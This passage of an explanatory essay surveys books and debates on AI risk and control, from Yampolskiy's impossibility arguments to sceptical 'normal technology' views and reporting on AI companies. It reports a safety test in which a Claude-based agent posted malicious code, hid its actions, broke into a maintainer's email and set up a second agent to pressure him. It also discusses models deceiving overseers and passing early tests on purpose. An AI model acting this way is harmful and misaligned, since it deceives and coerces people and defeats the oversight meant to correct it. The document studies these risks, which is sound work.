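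The judge is the hard part to build because nobody has written an exact test for "harms no one", whereas "halts" and "legal chess move" have exact meanings. Melo and colleagues call this the main difficulty in practice and describe their method as a starting point for alignment, not a solution. Their work shows that the theorems don't rule out a provably safe AI, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a useful one.

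*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues that its result supports Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's view that provably safe systems are the only way to a controllable AGI. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want engineers to change how they build AI, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there is no safe way to build a superintelligence.

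### Yampolskiy's reply

Yampolskiy had anticipated the objection. He quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine from outer space, but that fortunately they design their own machines. Yampolskiy replies that Russell is right in theory but that this is unlikely to work out in practice.

He supports this by pointing to a leading AI conference, where about 100 of some 10,000 people might go to a safety workshop. He infers that safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of building the first AGI. If each of them is ten times as productive as anyone else, they do the work of 1,000 people out of the equivalent of 10,900, and their chance rises to 9%. That leaves a 91% chance that the first AGI will be whatever kind was easiest to build.

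Yampolskiy is right that nobody can prove today's most capable AI systems safe. Companies grow their models by training them, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, and don't assemble them from parts with proven properties. A headcount is weaker support for his conclusion, because a few companies build the strongest models and some of their founders were worried about safety from the start. But even those companies train their models this way.

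He goes further and says people will never find a safe design for superintelligence, because "no such design is possible". None of his theorems shows this. He quotes Yudkowsky's older objection that such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence of how hard it is.

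Yampolskiy answers that the burden of proof is on anyone who says control is possible, and that they should meet it before building. That is a reasonable rule for companies that might be risking everyone's lives, but it doesn't show that control is impossible, because control could be possible even if no one has proved it.

### McKee's case for beginners

In *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, McKee (2023) summarises the argument of *Uncontrollable*. He argues that AI is quickly becoming more capable and that people may not be able to fully align or control advanced systems, which creates a risk even if control is possible. Because there is great uncertainty, he thinks people should be prudent and act now to make sure that AI develops safely.

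He explains this with everyday examples. In a talk at Carleton University, he defined human intelligence by pointing out that no other living thing has ever been able to bake cookies. The Charlatan, a campus newspaper, calls this definition eccentric, but it is a good example for beginners. Baking a cookie takes farming, trade, an oven and a recipe, so it shows how much power intelligence has given to a physically unimpressive animal. A more intelligent system might be able to do things as far beyond people as baking is beyond a chimpanzee.

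Bayesian Investor's *Uncontrollable* (2025) rates McKee's book well above other introductions to AI risk for readers who are new to AI. The book's title is more alarming than its text. McKee considered softer options, such as adding a question mark, but thought an alarming cover was fair because the heads of leading AI companies believed their own product could lead to extinction.

His argument is harder to refute than Yampolskiy's because he claims less. Even someone who thinks engineers will probably learn to control AI can accept it. Both Yampolskiy and the much more optimistic Will MacAskill endorsed the book. But an argument that both can accept doesn't help much with choosing a policy, because "be prudent" could mean paying for more research or closing the largest data centres.

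### What Barrat adds to his 2013 warning

Barrat published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, when few people took the subject seriously. A *Scientific American* review by someone who knew him noted that hardly anyone outside science fiction and a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts was making the book's argument. By 2025, he could point to AI products that his readers used.

*The Intelligence Explosion* starts by examining how present AI systems work. Barrat calls them "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal", and one chapter puts generative AI "on trial". Three chapters on the intelligence explosion follow. Publishers Weekly's review mentions bias and propaganda among the present problems, and the publisher's description in Playaway's audiobook listing includes the Israeli army's use of AI surveillance in Gaza. Barrat also interviews AI pioneers, and Kirkus's review says he sees competition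 between companies as driving the danger.

In the interviews, people who build or study AI explain why they are worried, which helps readers who can't judge the technical argument. But an author chooses whom to interview, and a famous researcher's fear is only as justified as the reasons for it.

The events since 2013 are good evidence that companies release systems they don't fully control, but much weaker evidence for Barrat's prediction that a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than people will emerge and probably try to destroy them. It isn't clear what "a million times" measures. If it means speed, the machine could do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds, but it would still have to wait for the results of experiments.

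### Hinton's book is still to come

Bulk Bookstore lists *Smarter Than Us*, by Hinton and Barss, for preorder. According to the publisher, the book will explain why machines may soon surpass people and what humanity can still do about it. For now, Hinton's public statements are the best guide to his views.

In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to control it. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he compared a person supervising a much more intelligent machine to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He also said that getting a system to produce answers people like is different from making sure it pursues the goals they intended.

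At the same event, Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, described a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Field reports that when a person got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the email of the person who maintained the code, and set up a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The agent deceived and pressured a person, which is what people who fear losing control expect from stronger systems, though one failure doesn't show that all control will fail.

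Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He had earlier doubted that control was impossible. These views are compatible, because a way to control AI could exist without anyone finding it in time.

Hinton doesn't seem to think safety requires control. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that someone who cared about humanity's future might try "lots and lots of bets" in the hope of developing "better beings", instead of just building a huge computer. Yampolskiy describes a similar outcome when he compares people to babies, who are usually safe with their far more intelligent parents but aren't in charge. He presents this as a choice between being looked after and being free. Hinton's approach requires most failed bets to be harmless, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is true only while the systems are weak.

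### Different answers about what to do

| Author | How likely is disaster? | When? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKee | Very uncertain, but likely enough to act on | Perhaps soon | Start making AI development safe now |
| Yampolskiy | People can't stay in control of a superintelligence, which could bring prosperity or extinction | No date | Build nothing without proof of control |
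| Barrat | A superintelligence would probably try to destroy people | After AGI, possibly very quickly | Set clear standards |
| Hinton | Nobody knows how to prevent loss of control | Sooner than he once expected | Try many ways of building AI that treats people well |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain with present methods | No date | Halt development worldwide |

Barrat's *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence* presents standards as a way for people to keep control of AI. Hinton also worries about harms that don't involve a takeover. Goldberg (2026) quotes him on massive job losses and on criminals and other bad actors using AI, which even perfect control over AI wouldn't prevent.

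Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Yampolskiy about whether alignment has a solution. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that with 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances. This is why a long halt makes sense to Yudkowsky, who told *The Bookseller* that *If Anyone Builds It* would be a success if a treaty stopped AI from becoming more capable. If Yampolskiy is right that alignment has no solution, the halt would have to be permanent.

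Yampolskiy's proposals vary. Courthouse News' *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book* reports that he wants everyone to stop developing AI. According to Taylor & Francis, he also suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, sorting AI into controllable and uncontrollable kinds, and giving systems an "undo" option. These measures make sense if some systems are safer than others, even though perfect control is impossible. But if no superintelligence can be safe, they make much less sense, because people could still build one after a limited moratorium ended. An undo option would also fail in the case he fears most, because a superintelligence could stop people from using it.

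In the 2020 paper he suggests instead combining many powerful but narrow AIs, each easier to control than a general system. This might preserve superhuman ability in some fields and leave the general thinking to people. AI companies have mostly sold general models that can write essays, repair software and act as agents.

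## What do reporters' books add about the companies building AI?

Yampolskiy wants companies to prove they can control a superintelligence before they build one, and McKee wants them to be prudent. Whether either hope is realistic depends on how a handful of companies behave. Three reporters have written books about these companies: Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (May 2025), Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (September 2026) and Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (October 2026). They disagree about superintelligence. Hao treats it mainly as a belief that gives the companies power, while Roose thinks the believers may well be right. Lovely also takes the possibility seriously, and wants people to stop trying to build it.

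### Hao's empire

Hao began covering AI in 2018. She is one of the few journalists to have gained inside access to OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. She spent three days at its office in 2019, then published an article contrasting its talk of openness with its growing secrecy. OpenAI refused to speak to her for the next three years and didn't cooperate with the book. She relied instead on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including over 90 current or former OpenAI employees, and on internal messages and documents. She also reported from Kenya, Colombia, Chile and Uruguay.

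She argues that the leading AI companies behave like colonial empires. In her account, they take writing and data that belong to other people, pay very little for much of the work, and employ so many AI researchers that few are left to check their claims independently. They justify this as a race against a worse empire. According to the climate news outlet Drilled, she says the companies extract labor, energy, minerals, land and water. *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, a review in Science News, called the book a "jaw-dropping indictment".

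In Kenya, Hao met people who had helped make ChatGPT safe enough to sell. OpenAI needed thousands of labelled examples to train a filter that would catch descriptions of violence and child abuse. Workers for a contractor in Nairobi read and sorted the passages for less than $4 an hour, and some told her that the work had damaged their mental health and their marriages. Their accounts show a company making its product safer for customers by passing some of the harm to people with little power to refuse, though they are not evidence about whether a future AI will be hostile.

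Hao thinks fear of AI also helps the companies, because people who believe a dangerous machine is inevitable can conclude that they should build it first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. The same reasoning later supported keeping OpenAI's research secret and raising ever more money.

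She portrays the fear as sincere. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, talked about building a bunker for the researchers before releasing AGI. Australian Book Review retells another of her stories, in which he worried that someone might cut off his hand and use it on a palm scanner to steal the company's secrets. Her argument is about how companies use the fear, so it can hold whether or not the fear is justified.

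Hao proposes smaller systems that serve a particular community. Her example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech recognition for the Māori language from about 300 hours of recordings, which speakers had donated for the purpose. She also wants stronger labour protections, more money for independent research and disclosure of what goes into training data. Independent research and disclosure would also help outsiders notice a dangerous model, but building small community systems wouldn't stop OpenAI from trying to build a superintelligence.

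### A thousand times too much water

Hao's chapter on the environment contained a serious error. Google had told the Chilean government that a proposed data centre in Cerrillos, part of greater Santiago, could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times what all 88,000 residents used. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, the blogger Andy Masley (2025) pointed out that her figure implied each resident used about 0.2 litres a day, roughly a tenth of what an adult needs to drink.

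Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December. She had relied on a Chilean government document that labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the residents' water use look a thousand times too small. She took full responsibility and accepted that checking whether the number made sense would have prevented the mistake.

| Version | Data centre, litres a year | Residents, litres a year | Data centre's use compared with residents' |
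|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 5.33 billion | 5.1 million | 1,045 times |
| Hao's correction | 5.33 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.05 times |
| If the centre used a fifth of its maximum | 1.07 billion | 5.1 billion | 0.21 times |

The last row reflects an objection that Masley still holds. The 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw, and its data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used only about a fifth of a similar allowance. He estimates that the Chilean centre would have added about 3% to demand on a water system serving some 650,000 people. Hao kept the maximum because there is no strong scientific consensus on how much to discount it, and because companies sometimes ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked a Spanish regional government for 48% more at three existing data centres. Her new wording, that the centre "could use" this much, is accurate, but readers would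 learn more if she gave both the maximum and Masley's estimate.

She also corrected a forecast of AI's worldwide water use. The first edition said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited had projected that AI would withdraw that much, largely for power stations, which return most of what they take. The researchers expected about a tenth of it to evaporate.

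Masley had called the Chilean figure the largest error he had found in any popular book, and he praised Hao for fixing both problems. The corrections remove some of the most striking evidence that data centres exploit poor countries' water supplies. They don't affect her reporting on Kenya or on OpenAI's leaders. That reporting is more relevant to whether the company would handle a dangerous system well.

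### Lovely's machine for producing labour

Lovely writes about the same companies from further away. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, he says he drew on hundreds of conversations with people including Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold companies accountable for their algorithms. He thinks the term AGI misleads people into picturing a new kind of mind. He argues that the companies want a machine that "produces labor itself", and he calls the attempt to build it the Obsoleting Project.

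Earlier machines replaced some workers but still needed others. A tractor did the work of many field hands, but a farmer had to drive it and a mechanic had to repair it. If machines could also do the driving, the repairs and the design of the next tractor, their owner would need no workers. Lovely calls the project an "inequality engine" because it uses investors' money to put other people out of work.

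Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), by Christopher Webb, opens with a friend of Webb's, a software engineer who has come to dread colleagues asking why he doesn't just give a problem to Claude. Claude usually solves it within minutes. The friend is fine with having the answer, but it bothers him that nobody sees him as an authority any more.

Lovely links ordinary job losses to the extreme dangers of AI. To replace an entire workforce, a company needs systems that can plan, work for long periods without supervision and operate other machines, and a system would need the same abilities to escape control. Once owners can do without workers, strikes also no longer threaten them, so people lose one of their main ways to object. Accepting this second point doesn't require believing that an AI will ever want anything.

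He therefore thinks the usual alignment problem covers only part of the danger. His "Alignment Polycrisis" has four layers. The first is that engineers have to get a machine to do what someone wants, and the second is that this person has to want the right things. The third is competition between companies, because he expects them to do only as much alignment work as helps them compete. The fourth is that governments use the fear of foreign rivals to justify racing.

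Competition alone could leave too little safety, as some invented figures show. Suppose a test would delay a product, cost its maker $1 billion in lost sales, and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The test is worth $5 billion to society. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so the test is worth only $0.5 billion to its shareholders, who would rather skip it. The example assumes that managers count only money, though some plainly care about more, but it doesn't require anyone at the company to be wicked or to doubt the danger. Before the book, Lovely argued in an interview with Nathan J. Robinson, *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, that self-regulation by companies isn't enough.

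His remedy is to stop. He admits he first looked for milder proposals, such as a "pause button", because he didn't want people to write him off as naive. He changed his mind partly because of the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with getting Ronald Reagan to reverse course on arms control. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because the United States and the Soviet Union never froze their arsenals, and Gorbachev's rise to power may explain the treaty just as well as the protests do.

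Reviewers were mostly friendly, at least in the lines Lovely quotes on his website. The Publishers Weekly reviewer called the book "a disquieting debut" with enough evidence to make even AI's boosters want to burn their electronics. Webb thought it proposed "some sensible ideas", but noted that Lovely takes a bird's-eye view of obsolescence instead of seeing it through the eyes of workers, as Hao often does. Before the book came out, a writer for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, criticised it as an example of a misleading choice between machines and humans, arguing that AI's fate will depend on the uses people design for it. Lovely would probably agree, since he complains that so few people get to design those uses.

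### Should AI's critics stop fighting each other?

Vox ran its interview with Lovely under the headline "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other". Some of these people warn about extinction, while others warn about harm AI already does, and many in the second group think the technology is a swindle. Lovely thinks both sides are partly wrong. He finds deep learning incredible but thinks the wrong people are applying it to the wrong things for the wrong reasons. He calls his alternative "AI reform".

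Jacobin repeats his examples of how poorly views on AI match the usual political camps. Musk has sided with the Service Employees International Union against Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen. Steve Bannon has agreed with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. If people this far apart can support the same measure, AI's critics presumably can too.

In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, shows how this might work without anyone changing their mind. He is sure that AI won't exterminate humanity, but he thinks what the big companies are really doing is bad enough, and that fear of extinction may help the movement against them.

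Such an alliance would be strongest on measures that help both sides, such as protecting whistleblowers or making companies liable for damage. It would come under strain if either side got what it wanted. A perfectly obedient AI that took everyone's job might satisfy someone who worried only about extinction, and a union might be satisfied with generous pay for displaced workers while the companies carried on towards superintelligence. The factual disagreement also matters more than Lovely's headline suggests, because anyone who expects AI to fail on its own has little reason to put political effort into stopping it.

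### Roose's believers

Roose takes the companies' beliefs more seriously than Hao does. According to the publisher's description of *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) on NetGalley, he conducted more than 150 interviews with people inside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and read unpublished company papers. The book follows people who thought AGI might cure diseases and people who feared it could kill everyone, but who still worked together to build it.

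His history weakens the charge that companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) reports that the executives behind the technology have been fighting about rogue AI "for a decade or more", and ten years ago they had no chatbot to sell. They could still have used the fear to attract researchers and donors, so the history doesn't rule out marketing as a motive.

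Roose also reports new details of the disagreements that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI. That split is one of the more worrying episodes for anyone who hopes conscientious people will slow the technology down. The founders left partly because they didn't trust OpenAI to be careful, and they then built one of its strongest competitors.

In a March 2025 *New York Times* column, before the book came out, Roose explained why he had come to expect AGI soon. He wrote that the people building it were alarmed, that the models kept improving, and that preparing too much seemed better than preparing too little. He recommended stronger defences against cyberattack, better energy infrastructure, rules against the most serious harms and teaching children about AI. These measures are much milder than Lovely's remedy, and most would be worth taking even if AGI never came.

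Insiders at AI companies see unreleased models and know which methods have stopped working, but it is hard to tell how much weight their beliefs deserve, because belief also affects who applies for the job. Suppose one AI engineer in ten thinks superintelligence is near, and those who do are twenty times as likely as the others to join a company trying to build it. About 69% of the engineers who joined would then have held that belief before seeing anything inside. According to Merchant, former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon said almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic thinks there is a decent chance their systems could kill us all by 2030. Even if Coxon is exactly right, differences in who chooses to work at these companies could explain part of that agreement.

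People who give something up for their beliefs are more convincing. When Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Lovely interviewed, left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right.

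*The AGI Chronicles* became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson praised its reporting, as did Ray Kurzweil, who has been predicting human-level AI for decades. Jacob Bacharach (2026) reviewed the book for The New Republic in *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*. He had a cheap OpenAI model list the book's many characters, and says that people who call such tools useless are wrong. But he thinks the public is right to distrust executives who are "by turns messianic and apocalyptic", and according to the review's subtitle, the future isn't set.

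### What can reporters find out?

Reporters can show what a company does when safety conflicts with its other goals. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Former employees told *Fortune* that the team never got it. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's technology chief the lawyers had said a new model could skip a safety review, but that when she asked the company's top lawyer, she learned this was untrue.

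The largest test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being candid with it. The board had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, which was supposed to protect the public if their interests conflicted. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with shares they were about to sell at a high price, and Altman was back in five days. Whether or not the board was right to fire him, the safeguard was much weaker in practice than its legal terms suggested.

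Accounts like these depend on who talks. Former employees may have grudges, and current ones may want to please their employer or damage a rival. OpenAI's exit agreements kept some of the best-informed people quiet. Reporters who get access can still be critical. Altman cooperated with Hagey and not with Hao, but Hagey's book still contains the story about the lawyers.

None of this shows whether a future system will have goals its makers didn't intend, since a careful company could build a misaligned AI by accident and a careless one might avoid doing so by luck. The risk of this kind of disaster is the chance that the system is dangerous multiplied by the chance that the company would release it anyway. Reporting bears mainly on the second. Suppose these books persuade a reader that the chance of release is 60% rather than 30%. If the reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the system will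 be dangerous, the overall risk rises from 0.3% to 0.6%, but if the reader thinks that chance is 50%, the risk rises from 15% to 30%.

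## Why do sceptical books call the danger hype?

Hao, Lovely and Roose disagree about superintelligence, but all three treat the companies as powerful. Other authors doubt that the technology is nearly as powerful as its makers claim. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024). The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025). Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025). Gary Marcus's *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) and Paris Marx's *Hyperscale* (2026) discuss some of the same topics.

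These books make four separate claims, though people often cite them as a single case against AI. Any of the claims could be true while the others are false. For example, a hospital's warning system can fail while a chatbot works well, and a company can profit from a correct warning.

| Claim | Where it is central | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Particular products don't work | *AI Snake Oil* | Tests of tools that predict illness, crime and people's futures |
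| Language models don't understand | *The AI Con* | An argument from linguistics about words and meaning |
| Talk of extinction serves the companies | *The AI Con*, *Hyperscale* | Who gains money and influence from it, and which harms it pushes aside |
| The belief comes from an ideology of salvation by technology | *More Everything Forever* | The history of the ideas, and the physical limits they ignore |

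### Products that don't work

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the word "AI" to "vehicle" in an imaginary language that has no other word for bicycles, lorries or spacecraft. Its speakers would argue furiously about whether vehicles were good for the environment, some thinking of bicycles and others of lorries. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that generative AI, which produces text and images, is useful though often unreliable. Their main target is predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to a person so that an official, doctor or employer can act on it.

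One of the best-documented failures is a tool for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Epic, which makes record-keeping software for many American hospitals, sold the tool as an early warning. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
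| The tool raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| The tool raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and doctors who answered every alert would have found sepsis about one time in eight. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain part of the gap in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). One of the sepsis tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a prescription predicts sepsis very well in old records but is no help on a ward, where the doctor already suspects it.

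Other forecasts fail because the answer isn't in the data. In a scientific contest that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in the book, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives were going at fifteen, including their school grades. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula using four facts.

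A tool can also fail despite a high accuracy figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an earlier essay about Toronto, where officials used an AI tool to predict when a beach was safe for swimming and the results went badly wrong. If the water is unsafe on ten days in a hundred, a tool that predicts "safe" every day is 90% accurate but misses all ten unsafe days.

This is strong evidence against a class of products that governments and companies still buy. It has little bearing on superintelligence, because the extinction debate isn't about systems like sepsis alarms, and a bad alarm doesn't show that a different kind of system, built in a different way, will also work badly.

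### Do language models understand what they write?

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for at least five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying things such as photos, recommending posts or products, transcribing and translating, and generating text and images. They argue that the shared label makes each kind look more intelligent. Someone who has chatted with a fluent program may trust another program that sets bail more readily. A favourable review in Publishers Weekly highlights their example of "driverless" taxis that usually need help from remote drivers.

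Their view of language models goes back to a thought experiment that Bender published with Alexander Koller in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn what words mean from the words alone. The New York Review of Books, quoted on the website of *The AI Con*, summarises the book's version as the claim that language models "do not think, and they do not understand".

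Bender and Hanna are right that readers imagine much of the mind they see in a chatbot, because until recently fluent language always came from a person. The thought experiment has been a worse guide to what models can do, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Their training text describes bears and sticks in far more detail than two islanders' small talk would, and developers also train models on images and on whether the code they write runs.

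The argument for danger depends on what a system can do. Stockfish doesn't understand chess in Bender's sense, but it still beats every human player. Bender could answer that language models still don't understand anything, but if a model can do everything that was supposed to require understanding, we can't infer much from that about what it might do next.

### Who gains from talk of extinction?

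*The AI Con* opens in late 2023, at an AI forum held by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that makes AI companies look powerful and distracts from people their products already hurt. One of those people is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. Software had searched 49 million photos and matched his driving licence to a picture of someone else stealing.

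Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) treats "doomers" and "boosters" as essentially alike, according to a review in netwars, because both talk about an imaginary superintelligence instead of present harm. The design magazine Eye quotes another of their complaints, that people worried about humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions, yet the field keeps building larger models that use more energy. This is a fair criticism of companies that warn about AI while building it, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the largest data centres shut.

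Marcus and Marx also think the fear benefits the industry. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus lists twelve immediate threats from generative AI, beginning with disinformation, and asks for stronger rights over data, legal liability for harm and independent oversight. Marx's *Hyperscale* is about data centres. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes Marx calling the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes products and makes ordinary harms look small. At one of Marx's book talks, Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Unlike Marx, Wennerberg assumes safety researchers are sincere, but finds it strange that they discuss everyone's death so calmly.

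Estimates at the forum ranged from 0 to 90%, which suggests that nobody there had a reliable way to estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities were too unreliable to guide policy. But unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is low. Companies can also gain from fear of a danger that is real, so the danger has to be judged on the evidence for it.

Later critics still suspect the motives behind the warnings, but they treat the question of danger separately. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, written after Amodei, Altman and Musk had backed calls to slow down, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect the three of self-interest but still think that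 dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### Salvation by technology

Becker asks where the belief in superintelligence came from and connects it to plans popular among Silicon Valley's billionaires, such as settling Mars, living for ever and filling the galaxy with people. He thinks the belief and the plans share an "ideology of technological salvation". This ideology reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, justifies endless growth, which is good for business, and offers an escape from all limits, including death. Within it, an all-powerful machine takes the role of a god that will save people or destroy them.

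His evidence is partly historical. He traces the ideas through science fiction, early writing on the singularity, and the philosophers and donors of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The rest is physics, and his best argument is about Mars. Its air is too thin to breathe, its dust is toxic, and radiation reaches the ground. Some mammals survived the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, but none could survive unprotected on Mars, so it makes a poor refuge from a disaster on Earth.

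Becker criticises the assumption that exponential growth will continue. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match the sun's entire output in roughly a thousand years. Growth in energy use has to stop before then, and Becker expects growth in computing to stop too.

Becker is right that every exponential ends, but progress in AI could slow down for good reasons and still pass the point where machines do research better than people. Neither the physics of the sun nor the history of the idea helps us predict whether that will happen. His remedy, taxing away personal fortunes above about $500 million, would weaken the people he distrusts whether or not AI is dangerous. He later made much the same criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares in The Atlantic.

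### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are the only authors here who offer a full alternative forecast. The law review site Jotwell traces the forecast to the fifth chapter of *AI Snake Oil*, and they developed it in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed nearly everything. They expect AI to do the same over decades, with people still in control.

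Sceptical books separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as the language model. Companies turn methods into products. People and organisations then change how they work to use the products, which is usually the slowest step. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign the buildings, the work and the training. Similarly, 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

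The need for safety slows progress further. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, could learn chess in hours by playing itself because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but it took more than two decades because crashing is too dangerous a way to learn.

This forecast doesn't depend on AI being bad at things. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, were puzzled when interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They said anyone persuaded by a weak model might not have understood the thesis. Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to university teachers, objects to the label because calling a technology normal can make it harder to refuse.

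### Is aligning the model the right defence?

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual picture of superintelligence. They think power, meaning the ability to change the world, is what matters, and that people get most of their power from tools. Modern humans would look superintelligent to their distant ancestors, though their brains are nearly the same. They think an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they doubt that the AI alone would be far ahead. The Ezra Klein Show named its October 2026 interview with Narayanan *Intelligence Isn't Power* after this idea.

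Alignment therefore has a limited part in Narayanan and Kapoor's plan. If a criminal asks a model to write a friendly email to an accountant, the model can't tell whether it is for marketing or the first step of a fraud, because only the criminal knows what comes next. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless, but accepting them would help the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be where the attack would do its damage, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. For the same reason, they would check orders for synthetic DNA instead of relying on a chatbot to recognise a terrorist.

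They think similar defences would work against an AI with bad goals of its own. They argue that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less, and limit its access to what the task needs. A robot that robbed a shop because its owner had asked for paper clips "as quickly as possible" would therefore never get a more important job. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements ruled it out.

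Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a clever enough system passes the early tests on purpose, so that people will trust it with more. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call deception an engineering problem and point out that defenders can inspect a system's internals and use other AIs to monitor it.

If layers of defence fail independently, four that each stop 90% of attacks let through only one in 10,000. But software can easily keep trying, and after 10,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is about 63%. An attacker that learns from each failure would need fewer attempts. So the defence works better against careless or clumsy systems than against the patient opponent in *If Anyone Builds It*.

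Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that organisations will be slow to trust AI, but in 2026 they often weren't. The agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a British safety test had real internet access before anyone had shown that it could be trusted. People did catch it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's hopes for monitoring.

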